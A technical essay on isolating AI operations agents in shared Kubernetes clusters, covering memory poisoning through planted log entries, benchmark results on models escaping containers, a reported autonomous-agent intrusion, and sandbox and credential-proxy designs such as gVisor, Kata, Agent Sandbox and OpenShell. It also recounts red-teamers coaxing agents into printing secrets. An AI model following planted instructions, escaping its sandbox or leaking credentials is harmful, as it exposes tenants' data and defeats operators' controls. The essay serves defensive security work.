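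Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested companies that rent out machines for AI work and found one that ignored this advice and ran customers' virtual clusters on shared nodes. From their own account, the researchers could see namespace names, node labels and hardware details belonging to the shared cluster. The software was more than two years out of date, network rules did not separate tenants properly, and the kubelets had public addresses. The researchers took an afternoon to build an attack that ran code in a second tenant, which they also owned. The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) attributes the problem to a configuration that went against the documentation. That is fair, but the case also shows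 that a separate API server helps little when the nodes underneath are exposed.

The same researchers found that another provider's monitoring dashboards showed each customer only their own data, but the dashboard's key to the underlying store could read every customer's logs and metrics. An operations agent with a key like that can read every tenant's logs even if its ServiceAccount is correctly scoped, because the request never goes through the Kubernetes API server. The store also needs separate credentials for each tenant.

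Dedicated clusters remove the shared nodes. Martin would also give each environment its own cloud account, so that an organisation can discard and rebuild it after a breach. But if the teams save money by giving one agent the credentials for all three clusters, an attacker who takes over that agent gains access to all three.

### How one tenant's logs reach another tenant

An administrator might keep a single agent and give it three ServiceAccounts, one per namespace, with trusted code choosing the token for each incident. The RBAC permissions are then correct for each incident, but the model still carries text from one incident to the next.

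For example, an attacker on the `analytics` team writes a log entry about a resolved incident in which connection timeouts stopped after someone routed traffic through a particular proxy. The agent saves this as a lesson. A week later, the checkout service in `payments` starts timing out. The agent recalls the lesson and uses its `payments` token to route checkout traffic through the attacker's proxy. The API server allows the edit because the agent's identity has permission to change that Deployment. A policy as narrow as `restart-only` would block the edit, but an agent with broader repair duties would need broader permissions.

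Data can travel the other way. If the agent remembers customer details from a `payments` log, an attacker can plant an instruction in `analytics` telling it to include recent incidents in its report. The agent then writes the details into `analytics` with a token that allows it to write there.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured how planted instructions survive in an agent's memory. They hid instructions in content that personal-assistant agents read, then started a new session with an ordinary request that did not mention the memory file. The table gives the share of 36 such attacks in which the agent saved the instruction and later carried it out.

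| Model | Saved to memory | Carried out in first later session | Carried out in fifth later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The attacks did not weaken over the five sessions. But every session used the same request and memory file, so the result doesn't show whether an old instruction would still surface among hundreds of newer notes. Each agent also had only one user, so the claim that an attack can pass from one tenant to another is an inference from how the memory works.

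Warnings in the prompt mostly affected whether an agent saved the instruction and had little effect once it was in memory. General advice to treat stored text with caution cut the saving rate to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it for Qwen. When Xu and colleagues told agents that they could inspect and delete suspicious entries, none deleted any.

An agent can carry credentials from one task or user to another without any attacker being involved. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent that sees an administrator's credentials while debugging and reuses them four days later for an unrelated task. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake in a set of simulated apps in *Whose Credential Is It?*. A shared memory of 763 logins returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. With ordinary retrieval of notes, however,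 agents used those credentials at most three times in 60 tasks.

Misuse became common when So and colleagues replaced the user's own credential with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models then used the wrong account in at least 28 of 35 runs. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but much of it returned when the named owner was false. An agent's memory should not hold credentials, and any owner label should come from the authenticated session rather than from the model, because an attacker may influence what the model writes.

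The safest approach to memory is to give each tenant a separate store, the only measure that removed exposure completely in So and colleagues' tests. Filtering a shared store by owner can also work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which either method blocked leaks between synthetic users. But filters need testing, because in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a search meant to stay within each agent's scope returned forbidden entries in 43.9% of 164 probes.

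Each tenant also needs a separate model context. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite instructions to protect it. In small tests in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one model call chose the actions of several simulated robots, and text planted in one robot's observations affected another's actions in 60% to 100% of runs. Using a separate call for each robot stopped the spread, although each robot remained vulnerable to text in its own observations.

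An agent should start each tenant's incident with an empty context and only that tenant's memory. This effectively makes it a separate agent for each tenant, and running a separate instance for each is easier to check. Those instances may still share a model server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack that recovered large parts of other users' prompts through the server's shared cache.

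Separate memories also have a drawback, because the agent can no longer apply a useful lesson from `storefront` to `payments`. Engineers could review such lessons and copy the safe ones into a runbook that every instance can read but not change.

### What each arrangement costs in diagnosis

Suppose checkout is slow because an `analytics` batch job is saturating the disk of the node they both run on. A cluster-wide agent can look up the node, list the pods on it and find the job. The `payments` agent can see which node its pods run on, but not the node's condition or the other team's pods. It might restart checkout or raise its memory limit, but neither would help. If the cluster's DNS service fails, all three namespace agents will report timeouts, but none can inspect the DNS pods.

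Virtual control planes can hide even more. vCluster's *Sync from Host to Virtual* explains that the syncer can show tenants a read-only view of the host's nodes, but under the hardening guide this stays off because it reveals shared infrastructure. The kubelet proxy is also off, which breaks `kubectl top node` and the collection of kubelet metrics. Syncing can also cause confusing faults. A network policy accepted by the tenant's API server does nothing on shared nodes unless the syncer copies it to the host, so an agent could read the policy, wrongly conclude that traffic is blocked and look for the fault elsewhere.

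An agent in a dedicated cluster can safely read the cluster's nodes and DNS service, and no other team's job can slow them down. This setup gives the best view of a single team's faults but requires the most machines and maintenance. If three such clusters share an image registry and it fails, their agents will investigate what look like three separate incidents.

Three teams in one company probably need only a separate agent and memory for each team, in separate namespaces, plus another agent for the shared components. The shared agent could read node conditions and DNS metrics without access to tenants' logs or Secrets, and answer fixed questions from the team agents, such as whether a node's disk is under pressure. It could tell the `payments` agent that the node is the problem. To identify the batch job responsible, it would have to list every team's pods, including names and annotations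 that an attacker in `analytics` may have written, so it may be better to leave that step to an engineer.

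## Agent Sandbox and the tests of container escape

Separate namespaces and virtual control planes usually leave tenants' pods on the same nodes, so code that breaks out of one team's container can reach the other teams' containers. The risk is greater when an operations agent runs code it has just written, such as a script that searches a large log, because an attacker who controls the agent also chooses the code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models can break out of a container, using SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

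### Eighteen planted weaknesses

Each of the benchmark's 18 tasks puts a model in a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod with a known weakness that the researchers planted. The model has a shell, usually root privileges inside the container, and a network connection to the host and the internet, but no search tool. The prompt tells it to escape but doesn't name the weakness. To succeed, it must submit the text of a file stored outside the container.

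The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the file is on that machine's disk. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, separated from the researchers' computer.

Four tasks involve Kubernetes and the tools around it, eight involve the software that runs containers, and six involve the kernel. A security expert rated their difficulty from 1, an obvious misconfiguration that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, to 5, a kernel or runtime flaw that might take an hour or two. Each model made five attempts at each task. The first models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and models added later could use up to 100 million.

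| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 (2.5M) | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5M) | Claude Opus 4.6 (100M) | GPT-5.5 (100M) | Claude Mythos Preview (100M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 69% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 66% | 64% | 84% |

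(The paper's text reports no early successes at level 5, but its full results show Opus 4.5 succeeding twice on one kernel task. It also gives Opus 4.5's overall rate as 49% in one place and 56% in another.)

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. Some of the improvement over the first models comes from a larger token budget, because success rose roughly with the logarithm of that budget. Attackers can also buy more tokens, and many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar each.

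All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with the model crashing its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. But in a shared cluster, a failed escape can still do damage. Some crashes in the longer runs took down the whole virtual machine, and a similar crash on a shared node would stop every tenant's pods on it.

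A low score did not always mean that a model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, about half GPT-5's rate, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. Nearly half of its attempts included some form of refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. An attacker who can persuade a model to continue may succeed more often.

These rates do not measure the chance of escaping from a well-run cluster. Every weakness had a published exploit, some of the kernels were about ten years old, and nobody was monitoring the containers. The researchers also excluded escapes through a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from their host.

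### What the strictest pod profile would have blocked

Many of the planted weaknesses are settings that the Restricted Pod Security Standard forbids. Marchand and colleagues did not run the tasks under that profile, but comparing its rules with what each exploit needs gives a reasonable estimate of which exploits it would block.

| Would Restricted block it? | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Yes, because it forbids the setting (7) | Privileged container; access to Docker's control socket; writable host directory; the host's process namespace; three powerful Linux capabilities, one task each |
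| Probably, because it removes something the exploit needs (5) | A 2019 flaw in runc, which needs root in the container; two kernel flaws that need system calls the default seccomp filter refuses; a kernel flaw and a Kubernetes routing flaw that need raw network access |
| Only if other namespaces enforce it too (1) | A ServiceAccount that may create pods |
| Not reliably (5) | The Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe kernel flaws; a 2024 flaw in runc; a flaw in CRI-O; a flaw in `kubectl cp` |

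(runc is the program that starts most containers, and CRI-O is one of the programs through which Kubernetes manages them on a node.)

The profile would probably have stopped 12 of the 18 escapes, including five of the six easiest. It adds no run-time overhead, so administrators should apply it before considering anything more elaborate.

Stronger isolation would help with three of the other six. Two of them, Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, were flaws in how Linux handles memory and cached files, and programs reach that code through ordinary system calls that a filter has to allow. The benchmark's versions overwrite files on the host. That may depend on a mounted directory that Restricted forbids, but forbidding the mount would not fix the kernel. The third, a 2024 flaw in runc, exposed part of the host's file system as a container started. gVisor and Kata Containers would help with the first two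 by keeping the workload's system calls away from the host's copy of the flawed kernel code, and with the third by starting the workload with a program other than runc.

Of these three vulnerabilities, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could exploit only Dirty Pipe. Mythos Preview exploited Dirty Pipe and the 2024 runc flaw in all five attempts, and Dirty COW in three.

The remaining three escapes would still work under stronger isolation. The CRI-O flaw is in software that prepares the pod before the sandbox starts. In the `kubectl cp` task, a scheduled job on the host copies files out of the container, and the container sends back a malicious archive. The third escape relies on a valid ServiceAccount token. Stronger isolation also would not have stopped a shortcut the researchers found while building the benchmark, in which models skipped the planted weakness and logged in to the virtual machine over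 the network with its default SSH credentials.

Vendors have fixed the three flaws that isolation protects against, so an up-to-date cluster would resist those exploits anyway. The better reason for stronger isolation is to protect against kernel flaws that nobody has patched yet. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure that protection because it uses only known flaws.

### How gVisor and Kata Containers handle a system call

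A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data over the network. In an ordinary container, these calls go to the host's kernel, which refuses those that the seccomp filter forbids and carries out the rest. The threat model for containerd, which manages containers on many Kubernetes nodes, lists the host kernel as the primary security boundary. gVisor and Kata each put another kernel between the container and the host's kernel.

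Suppose an agent's script opens a log file. Under gVisor, this happens:

1. The script makes the usual system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel can carry it out, and passes it to the Sentry, a reimplementation of the Linux kernel that runs as an ordinary process.
3. The Sentry checks the path and permissions and keeps its own record of open files. It can handle some calls entirely by itself.
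4. If the Sentry needs something from the node, such as the file's contents, gVisor gets it through a limited set of host system calls.
5. The Sentry returns the result to the script.

An attacker can't use a flaw in Linux's own pipe code this way, because the Sentry has separate code for pipes. A full escape normally needs both a flaw in the Sentry and a host kernel flaw that the permitted calls can reach. Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* guide correctly states that the container never touches the host kernel directly, but gVisor itself does, so the host kernel still has to handle that smaller set of calls safely.

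Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine:

1. The script makes the same system call.
2. The processor passes it to the guest kernel, a real Linux kernel inside the virtual machine.
3. The guest kernel carries it out, with no help from the host if the data is already in the guest's memory.
4. If it needs the disk or the network, it sends a request to a virtual device. A program on the host called a virtual machine monitor provides that device.
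5. The guest kernel returns the result to the script.

Dirty Pipe would still work inside an unpatched guest, but it would give the attacker control of only that guest. To break out of it, the attacker needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the virtual devices or KVM (the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines).

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, the last time by finding and using previously unknown flaws. The model did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor with few virtual devices, though it crashed the host. Kata can run on several monitors, so the administrator's choice of monitor matters.

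| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the program's calls | The host's | The Sentry | A guest Linux kernel |
| What still has to be secure | The host kernel | The Sentry, and the host kernel for a smaller set of calls | The virtual machine monitor, its devices and KVM |
| Special hardware support | None | None | Virtualisation, which may have to be nested if the node is itself a virtual machine |

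### What the extra kernel costs

*Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents that a healthcare company runs on Kubernetes, reports that gVisor added two to five milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The agents' calls to their language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the slowdown.

Those agents spend most of their time waiting for a model, while a script that searches logs spends more of its time reading files. A ten-minute search that did little besides read files might take 12 to 14 minutes under gVisor, which seems acceptable for an occasional diagnosis.

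Compatibility can be a bigger problem than speed. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor causes trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of Linux system calls. It also argues that containers and small virtual machines require too much setup for Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes instead to confine a process with Linux's own security features, and aims for a startup time under ten milliseconds. However, the process would still share the host's kernel, so it could still exploit a flaw like Dirty Pipe.

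Kata's guest kernel is real Linux, so it should run more tools unchanged, but each pod must start a virtual machine and reserve memory for another kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine, puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. A full Kata pod takes longer because Kubernetes also has to schedule it and start its containers.

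For scripts that only parse logs, gVisor is probably the easier choice, especially on rented cloud machines without nested virtualisation. Kata makes more sense for code that needs a debugger or unusual system calls. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat hypervisor isolation as the minimum, which also favours Kata. Kubernetes' usual port forwarding to pods doesn't work with either one, so clients need a separate proxy.

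An administrator makes these options available through a RuntimeClass, an object that names a way of running containers. A pod selects one with a single line, such as `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. A pod without that line gets the node's default, which is usually an ordinary container.

### What Agent Sandbox adds

An agent's code often needs a single pod that has its own files and may sit idle for hours before resuming. A Deployment manages interchangeable pods, and a StatefulSet manages a numbered group of pods. Kubernetes' developers say that people can imitate a single workspace by combining a StatefulSet of size one with separate network and storage objects, but that managing thousands of these combinations is impractical.

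Agent Sandbox is their replacement. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) introduced the open-source project in November 2025, and SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for running applications, oversees it. Kubernetes' *Overview* of the project describes four new kinds of object:

- A Sandbox manages one pod with a stable hostname and, if needed, storage that survives restarts. Its controller can pause the pod, resume it or delete it at a set time.
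- A SandboxTemplate holds a reusable pod specification.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes running, built from a template, before anyone needs them.
- A SandboxClaim requests one of those running sandboxes.

The objects use the `v1beta1` version of the project's API, and the installation guide uses release 1.0.2 as its example.

Agent Sandbox creates and manages pods but leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata. The *Overview*'s shortest example specifies only a name and an image, so on a cluster with the usual default runtime, it would create an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel.

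Warm pools avoid the wait of about a second for a new pod to start. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's managed version can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. Pools refill more slowly, with a sustained limit of roughly 70 to 85 new sandboxes per second for one pool, according to Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment*. At 300 claims per second, a pool of 1,000 would be empty in under five seconds, so heavy users have to divide their capacity among several pools.

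An operations agent is unlikely to get near these limits. If it uses one or two sandboxes per incident, a pool of ten is plenty. With a limit of 512 MiB each, those ten would use at most 5 GiB of memory while idle.

Warm pools also make it practical to discard sandboxes after use. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry an attacker's files from one user to the next. This advice conflicts with the persistent storage and resumption that Agent Sandbox offers, since a snapshot of a compromised sandbox is still compromised when resumed. For code that reads tenants' logs, it is safer to use a fresh sandbox for each incident and save any useful results elsewhere.

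Google's managed version, GKE Agent Sandbox, became generally available in May 2026. It supports gVisor and network rules that block traffic by default, and it can suspend idle pods and resume them within seconds. Red Hat (2026) announced its own build with Kata support in July and expected to add suspend and resume later. On Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, users can install the open-source project and use it with Azure's Kata runtime. An example in the Kubernetes project's documentation gives each user's agent its own small virtual machine this way.

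Royal and Hockin also introduced Agent Substrate, an open-source Google project for much larger systems. It moves agents on and off machines that are already running, and uses its own small control plane to avoid some Kubernetes limits. Google designed it for millions of tool calls that each last less than a second. It adds speed and density, and uses Agent Sandbox for isolation and snapshots.

That design could weaken controls at the API server. If Agent Substrate places an agent without creating a Kubernetes object, an admission policy cannot check that placement and can cover only the pods that were already running. Operations agents for three teams do not need that scale, so the teams have little reason to accept the added uncertainty.

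### A hardened specification

The Agent Sandbox project publishes an example admission policy, Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, that rejects unsafe Sandbox objects. This specification follows the policy and adds the two settings that the Restricted profile also requires:

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: log-search
  namespace: agent-code
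spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      hostNetwork: false
      hostPID: false
      hostIPC: false
      tolerations:
      - effect: NoSchedule
        key: sandbox.gke.io/runtime
        value: gvisor
        operator: Equal
      nodeSelector:
        sandbox.gke.io/runtime: gvisor
      containers:
      - name: runner
        image: registry.example/log-tools:3
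        securityContext:
          privileged: false
          runAsNonRoot: true
          runAsUser: 1000
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          seccompProfile:
            type: RuntimeDefault
          capabilities:
            drop: ["ALL"]
        resources:
          limits:
            cpu: "500m"
            memory: "512Mi"
```

From top to bottom, the security settings do the following:

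- `runtimeClassName` selects gVisor. The policy accepts no other value, so an administrator who prefers Kata has to change that rule.
- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps Kubernetes from placing a token in the pod. The pod still has a ServiceAccount, but code inside can't prove that identity to the API server.
- The three `host` lines keep the pod out of the node's network, process list and inter-process communication.
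- `tolerations` and `nodeSelector` send the pod to nodes that have gVisor and that Google's service reserves for sandboxes. Other clusters need their own labels. If code does escape, it lands on a node where the operations agent's own pod, and its token, should not be running.
- The `securityContext` settings satisfy the Restricted profile's rules on root access, privileges, capabilities and system calls. The seccomp filter may add little under gVisor, but it would help if someone later changed the runtime.
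- The resource limits stop a runaway script from starving the node's other pods.

The policy also forbids mounting directories from the node, using the node's ports, changing kernel settings, and exposing an unmasked view of the kernel's process information, none of which appear in this specification. It also forbids projected volumes that contain tokens or certificates. Without that rule, someone could turn off the automatic token and mount one by hand, which the Restricted profile would allow.

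The policy and the profile each cover gaps in the other. The policy doesn't list rules for `allowPrivilegeEscalation` or `seccompProfile`, and its example of an acceptable Sandbox lacks both. In a namespace that enforces Restricted, the API server would accept that Sandbox and then reject its pod. The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so an ordinary pod in the same namespace could still have a token or run without gVisor.

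The listed controls also don't stop a sandbox from loading the Secrets in its namespace, so `agent-code` should contain none. The sandbox also needs a network rule to block the cloud metadata service, which can hand out credentials for the node's cloud account. The policy's documentation claims that staying off the node's network effectively blocks this service, but on many clusters an ordinary pod can reach it too.

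### Why the agent and its code should run apart

The specification suits a script but not the operations agent, which needs a token to read or repair the cluster. Suppose an administrator puts the agent from the three-tenant example in a gVisor sandbox and restores its token. The planted log line can still make the agent list the Secrets in `payments`. The Sentry handles the system calls and sends the encrypted request, and the API server returns the passwords as before. Under Kata, the guest kernel would send the same request. Both runtimes limit the agent's access to the host kernel, but neither changes what it can do through the Kubernetes API.

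An attacker with the right permissions can get around the sandbox. In the benchmark's ServiceAccount task, the model uses a token to create a privileged pod with access to the host's files. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in all five attempts. A new pod doesn't inherit the runtime of the pod that requested it, so an attacker in a gVisor sandbox could leave out `runtimeClassName` and get an ordinary container.

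A similar intrusion occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent got into a program that processes datasets and read a ServiceAccount token. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the agent used its access to create a privileged pod and gained root access to a node. A storage driver's role allowed the agent to create pods across the cluster, and no admission policy blocked privileged ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruder collected cluster credentials and moved into several other clusters. The company has since tightened its admission controls.

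The token and the generated code should therefore be in different pods. If the `payments` agent wants to search a large log, the work could go like this:

1. The agent asks a tool server for the log. The tool server fetches it with a token that can read logs in `payments`.
2. The agent writes a search script and sends it to a second tool server, which claims a fresh sandbox and copies in the script and the log.
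3. The script runs without a token, and the second tool server returns its output to the agent.
4. The second tool server deletes the sandbox.

An attacker who controls the script gets a copy of the log and some processor time. The attacker can reach the API server with any authority only through the agent's other tools, where RBAC and admission policies apply.

The second tool server needs its own token and should have a narrow role. Permission to create Sandbox objects is close to permission to create pods, because the caller writes the pod template. Letting the tool server create only SandboxClaims is safer, because its sandboxes then come from a template that an administrator wrote.

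Separation does not make the script's output trustworthy. The log may contain planted instructions, and a malicious script can print new ones, so the agent may read them and misuse its tools. The script could also send the log to an outside server unless a network rule prevents it.

The agent also loses some flexibility. A script with a token could list 200 Deployments, find a few with unusual memory limits and immediately fetch their recent events. Without a token, the script can only analyse data the agent has already collected. If it also needs the events, the agent has to fetch them and run another script, which adds at least one more call to the model.

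Some tests don't work in a separate sandbox. If checkout can't reach its database, a connection test from `agent-code` may still succeed because different network rules apply there. The test has to run from a pod in `payments` with the same labels as checkout, so the agent would need a typed tool for that one test, or an engineer would have to run it.

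## OpenShell: network and credential limits outside the agent

A sandbox separates an agent's code from its node, but the code may still be able to read credentials and send data anywhere the network allows. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, ran into both problems repeatedly. In July 2026, after six months of assessing agents, it published its findings in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. The agents that it managed to exploit usually had the same failures:

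- Nothing restricted who could use the agent.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted the network traffic leaving the agent's environment.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The testers often just said they were debugging or were administrators, and one agent then wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its environment. A second model that reviewed commands helped little because it tended to accept `pytest` and `npm install`. Coding agents need those commands, but both can run code an attacker has chosen.

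Where egress rules were strict, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their work slower and less reliable. They still obtained several secrets by leading agents, step by step, to print them in the chat, because blocking the network does not stop an agent from repeating a secret it can read.

The red team gives no counts or success rates, and most of its agents took instructions through chat. An operations agent that reads logs may be harder for an attacker to steer, but the last three failures are just as damaging once the attacker controls it. The red team recommends enforcing limits outside the model. It suggests several tools for this, including OpenShell, an open-source program NVIDIA announced in March 2026 that runs agents in sandboxes.

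### Where OpenShell enforces its rules

NVIDIA's *Architecture* documentation for OpenShell describes three main parts. On Kubernetes, the agent runs in a sandbox pod with a small program that starts and restricts it. A supervisor in another pod checks the agent's network requests and adds credentials to them. A central service, which NVIDIA calls the gateway, stores policies and credentials and manages the sandboxes. (Elsewhere in this subject, "gateway" usually means a service between agents and tool servers.)

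Before the agent starts, the program in its pod applies two Linux kernel features. Landlock limits which files the agent can open, and seccomp limits its system calls. These restrictions also cover every process the agent starts later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that this matters because an agent's own software can check a command before running it but can't see or control what the resulting process does.

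The program in the pod passes each network request to the supervisor, and a Kubernetes network policy blocks any other route out. The program makes no policy decisions because it is on the same side of the boundary as the agent.

This design is recent. According to NVIDIA's documentation from June 2026, the supervisor then ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An attacker who broke those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the process that handled the credentials. The supervisor now runs in a separate pod, so the attacker must also break out of the agent's pod. If both pods run on one node as ordinary containers, a kernel flaw could still expose the supervisor, so putting them on different nodes is safer.

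The network policy works only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it, which administrators need to verify. They also need to restrict who can change the policy and the labels it relies on. An operations agent therefore shouldn't have permission to patch pods or network policies in its own namespace, since it could use that permission to remove its own network restrictions.

OpenShell freezes the agent if the supervisor disconnects, and eventually terminates it if the connection doesn't recover. This is the secure choice, but a network fault between pods could stop the agent just when engineers want it to investigate that fault.

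### How the rules are written

Suppose the `payments` agent needs to read its team's runbooks on GitHub. This policy follows the format in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /proc, /dev/urandom]
  read_write: [/tmp, /dev/null]
network_policies:
  runbooks:
    endpoints:
    - host: api.github.com
      port: 443
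      protocol: rest
      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
      - allow:
          method: GET
          path: /repos/example/runbooks/**
    binaries:
    - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

The agent can open only the paths listed in the file rules. Those rules stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, but network rules can change while the sandbox is running. The `include_workdir` line makes the agent's working directory writable, so the agent's settings and skill files should be kept elsewhere. An attacker who edits those files could influence later sessions or run code through another program.

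The network rule lets GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, read one repository. Two of its lines are easy to forget. Without `protocol: rest`, the supervisor checks the destination but allows any method and path. Without `enforcement: enforce`, the rule runs in the default `audit` mode, in which the supervisor logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* recommends starting in `audit` mode to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to `enforce`.

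The list of programs also has a limitation, because a rule can authorise an unlisted program if one of its parent processes is listed. Listing the agent's main program therefore lets the scripts it starts use the rule's destination too, and listing Python lets any Python script use it.

Access to a language model needs a provider profile, which combines a credential's description with network rules. This one follows the format in NVIDIA's *Providers v2*:

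```yaml
id: ops-model
display_name: Operations model
description: Model API for the payments agent
category: inference
inference_capable: true
credentials:
- name: api_key
  env_vars: [MODEL_API_KEY]
  required: true
  auth_style: bearer
  header_name: authorization
endpoints:
- host: model.example.com
  port: 443
  protocol: rest
  enforcement: enforce
  rules:
  - allow:
      method: POST
      path: /v1/chat/completions
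binaries:
- /usr/local/bin/ops-agent
```

An administrator gives the key to the gateway instead of storing it in the profile. The agent gets an environment variable named `MODEL_API_KEY` that holds a placeholder. If the agent prints its environment, as the red team persuaded other agents to do, it reveals only the placeholder.

### One request from the agent to GitHub

If the runbooks are private, the agent also needs a GitHub token. Suppose an administrator has stored one, with a profile that limits it to that repository. When the agent asks for `checkout.md`, the request travels like this:

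1. `gh` reads the placeholder from its environment, puts it in the request where the token would normally go, and tries to connect to `api.github.com`.
2. The program in the sandbox intercepts the attempt through seccomp. It identifies `gh` from the kernel's process information, so a script can't simply claim to be `gh`. OpenShell also records a hash of the program on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes.
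3. The request goes to the supervisor over the only permitted channel.
4. The supervisor checks the host, port and program against the policy, and looks up GitHub's address itself.
5. The supervisor decrypts the request, using a temporary certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, and checks the method and path.
6. The supervisor checks that the profile allows the token at this destination, then replaces the placeholder with the real token.
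7. The supervisor sends the request to GitHub and relays the response to `gh`.

The check in step 6 is fairly new, and *Providers v2* still listed it as future work in May. Without it, a compromised agent could apparently send the GitHub placeholder to another permitted web service, and the supervisor would replace it with the real token. By November, NVIDIA's overview of version 0.1 described placeholders as resolving only at destinations the profile authorises. Administrators of older installations should upgrade before they rely on this protection.

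A permitted service might still expose the token. OpenShell can optionally replace placeholders in the body of a request with real credentials, for services that expect them there. If an administrator enabled this for an address that accepts comments, an attacker could get the agent to post the placeholder as a comment, and the real token would probably appear in the published text. The option is off by default and should stay off for any service that displays what it receives.

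### Why address rules fail for named services

Kubernetes' standard network policies identify destinations outside the cluster by IP address range. This works well for a database with a fixed address, but a service such as GitHub has many addresses that can change. If an administrator allows only the current addresses, the agent may later lose access. Allowing a much larger range avoids that problem but also lets the agent reach other services.

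A rule that allows only one exact address can still be too broad. Content delivery networks serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses, so a rule that permits one customer's site may also permit an attacker's site.

OpenShell's rules identify a service by name, and the supervisor looks up the address itself, so the agent can't supply a false one. The supervisor also requires the website named inside the web request to match the approved destination. Without this check, an attacker could connect to a permitted site on a shared network and then request a different site from that network.

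Whoever controls a domain decides which address it points to, so an attacker could point one at a private service inside the cluster. By default, the supervisor rejects private addresses unless the policy contains the exact hostname. It always rejects the address range that AWS, Google Cloud and Azure use for their metadata services.

Some services require the client to make its own encrypted connection, so the administrator has to set `tls: skip` for those connections. The supervisor still limits which programs can connect and to which destinations, but it can't read the request or insert a credential.

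### Data leaks through permitted destinations

*OpenShell Security Best Practices* warns that every permitted destination is a possible route for stolen data. The connection an agent needs most is the one to its model, and it sends the model whatever it has read, which may include customer data from a log. This may be acceptable if only the company can see those requests. But an attacker can open an account with the same model provider, plant that account's key in a log line, and have the agent use the key to send stolen data to the account.

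In June, NVIDIA warned about this and told administrators not to add model providers to the ordinary network rules. At the time, OpenShell sent model traffic through a special internal address and supplied the key itself. In the November design, the agent uses the provider's normal address under ordinary rules, so the warning seems relevant again. The profile above permits only chat requests, which blocks file uploads, but the attacker might still be able to read chat requests in their account's history. A company proxy that accepts only the company's keys would prevent this.

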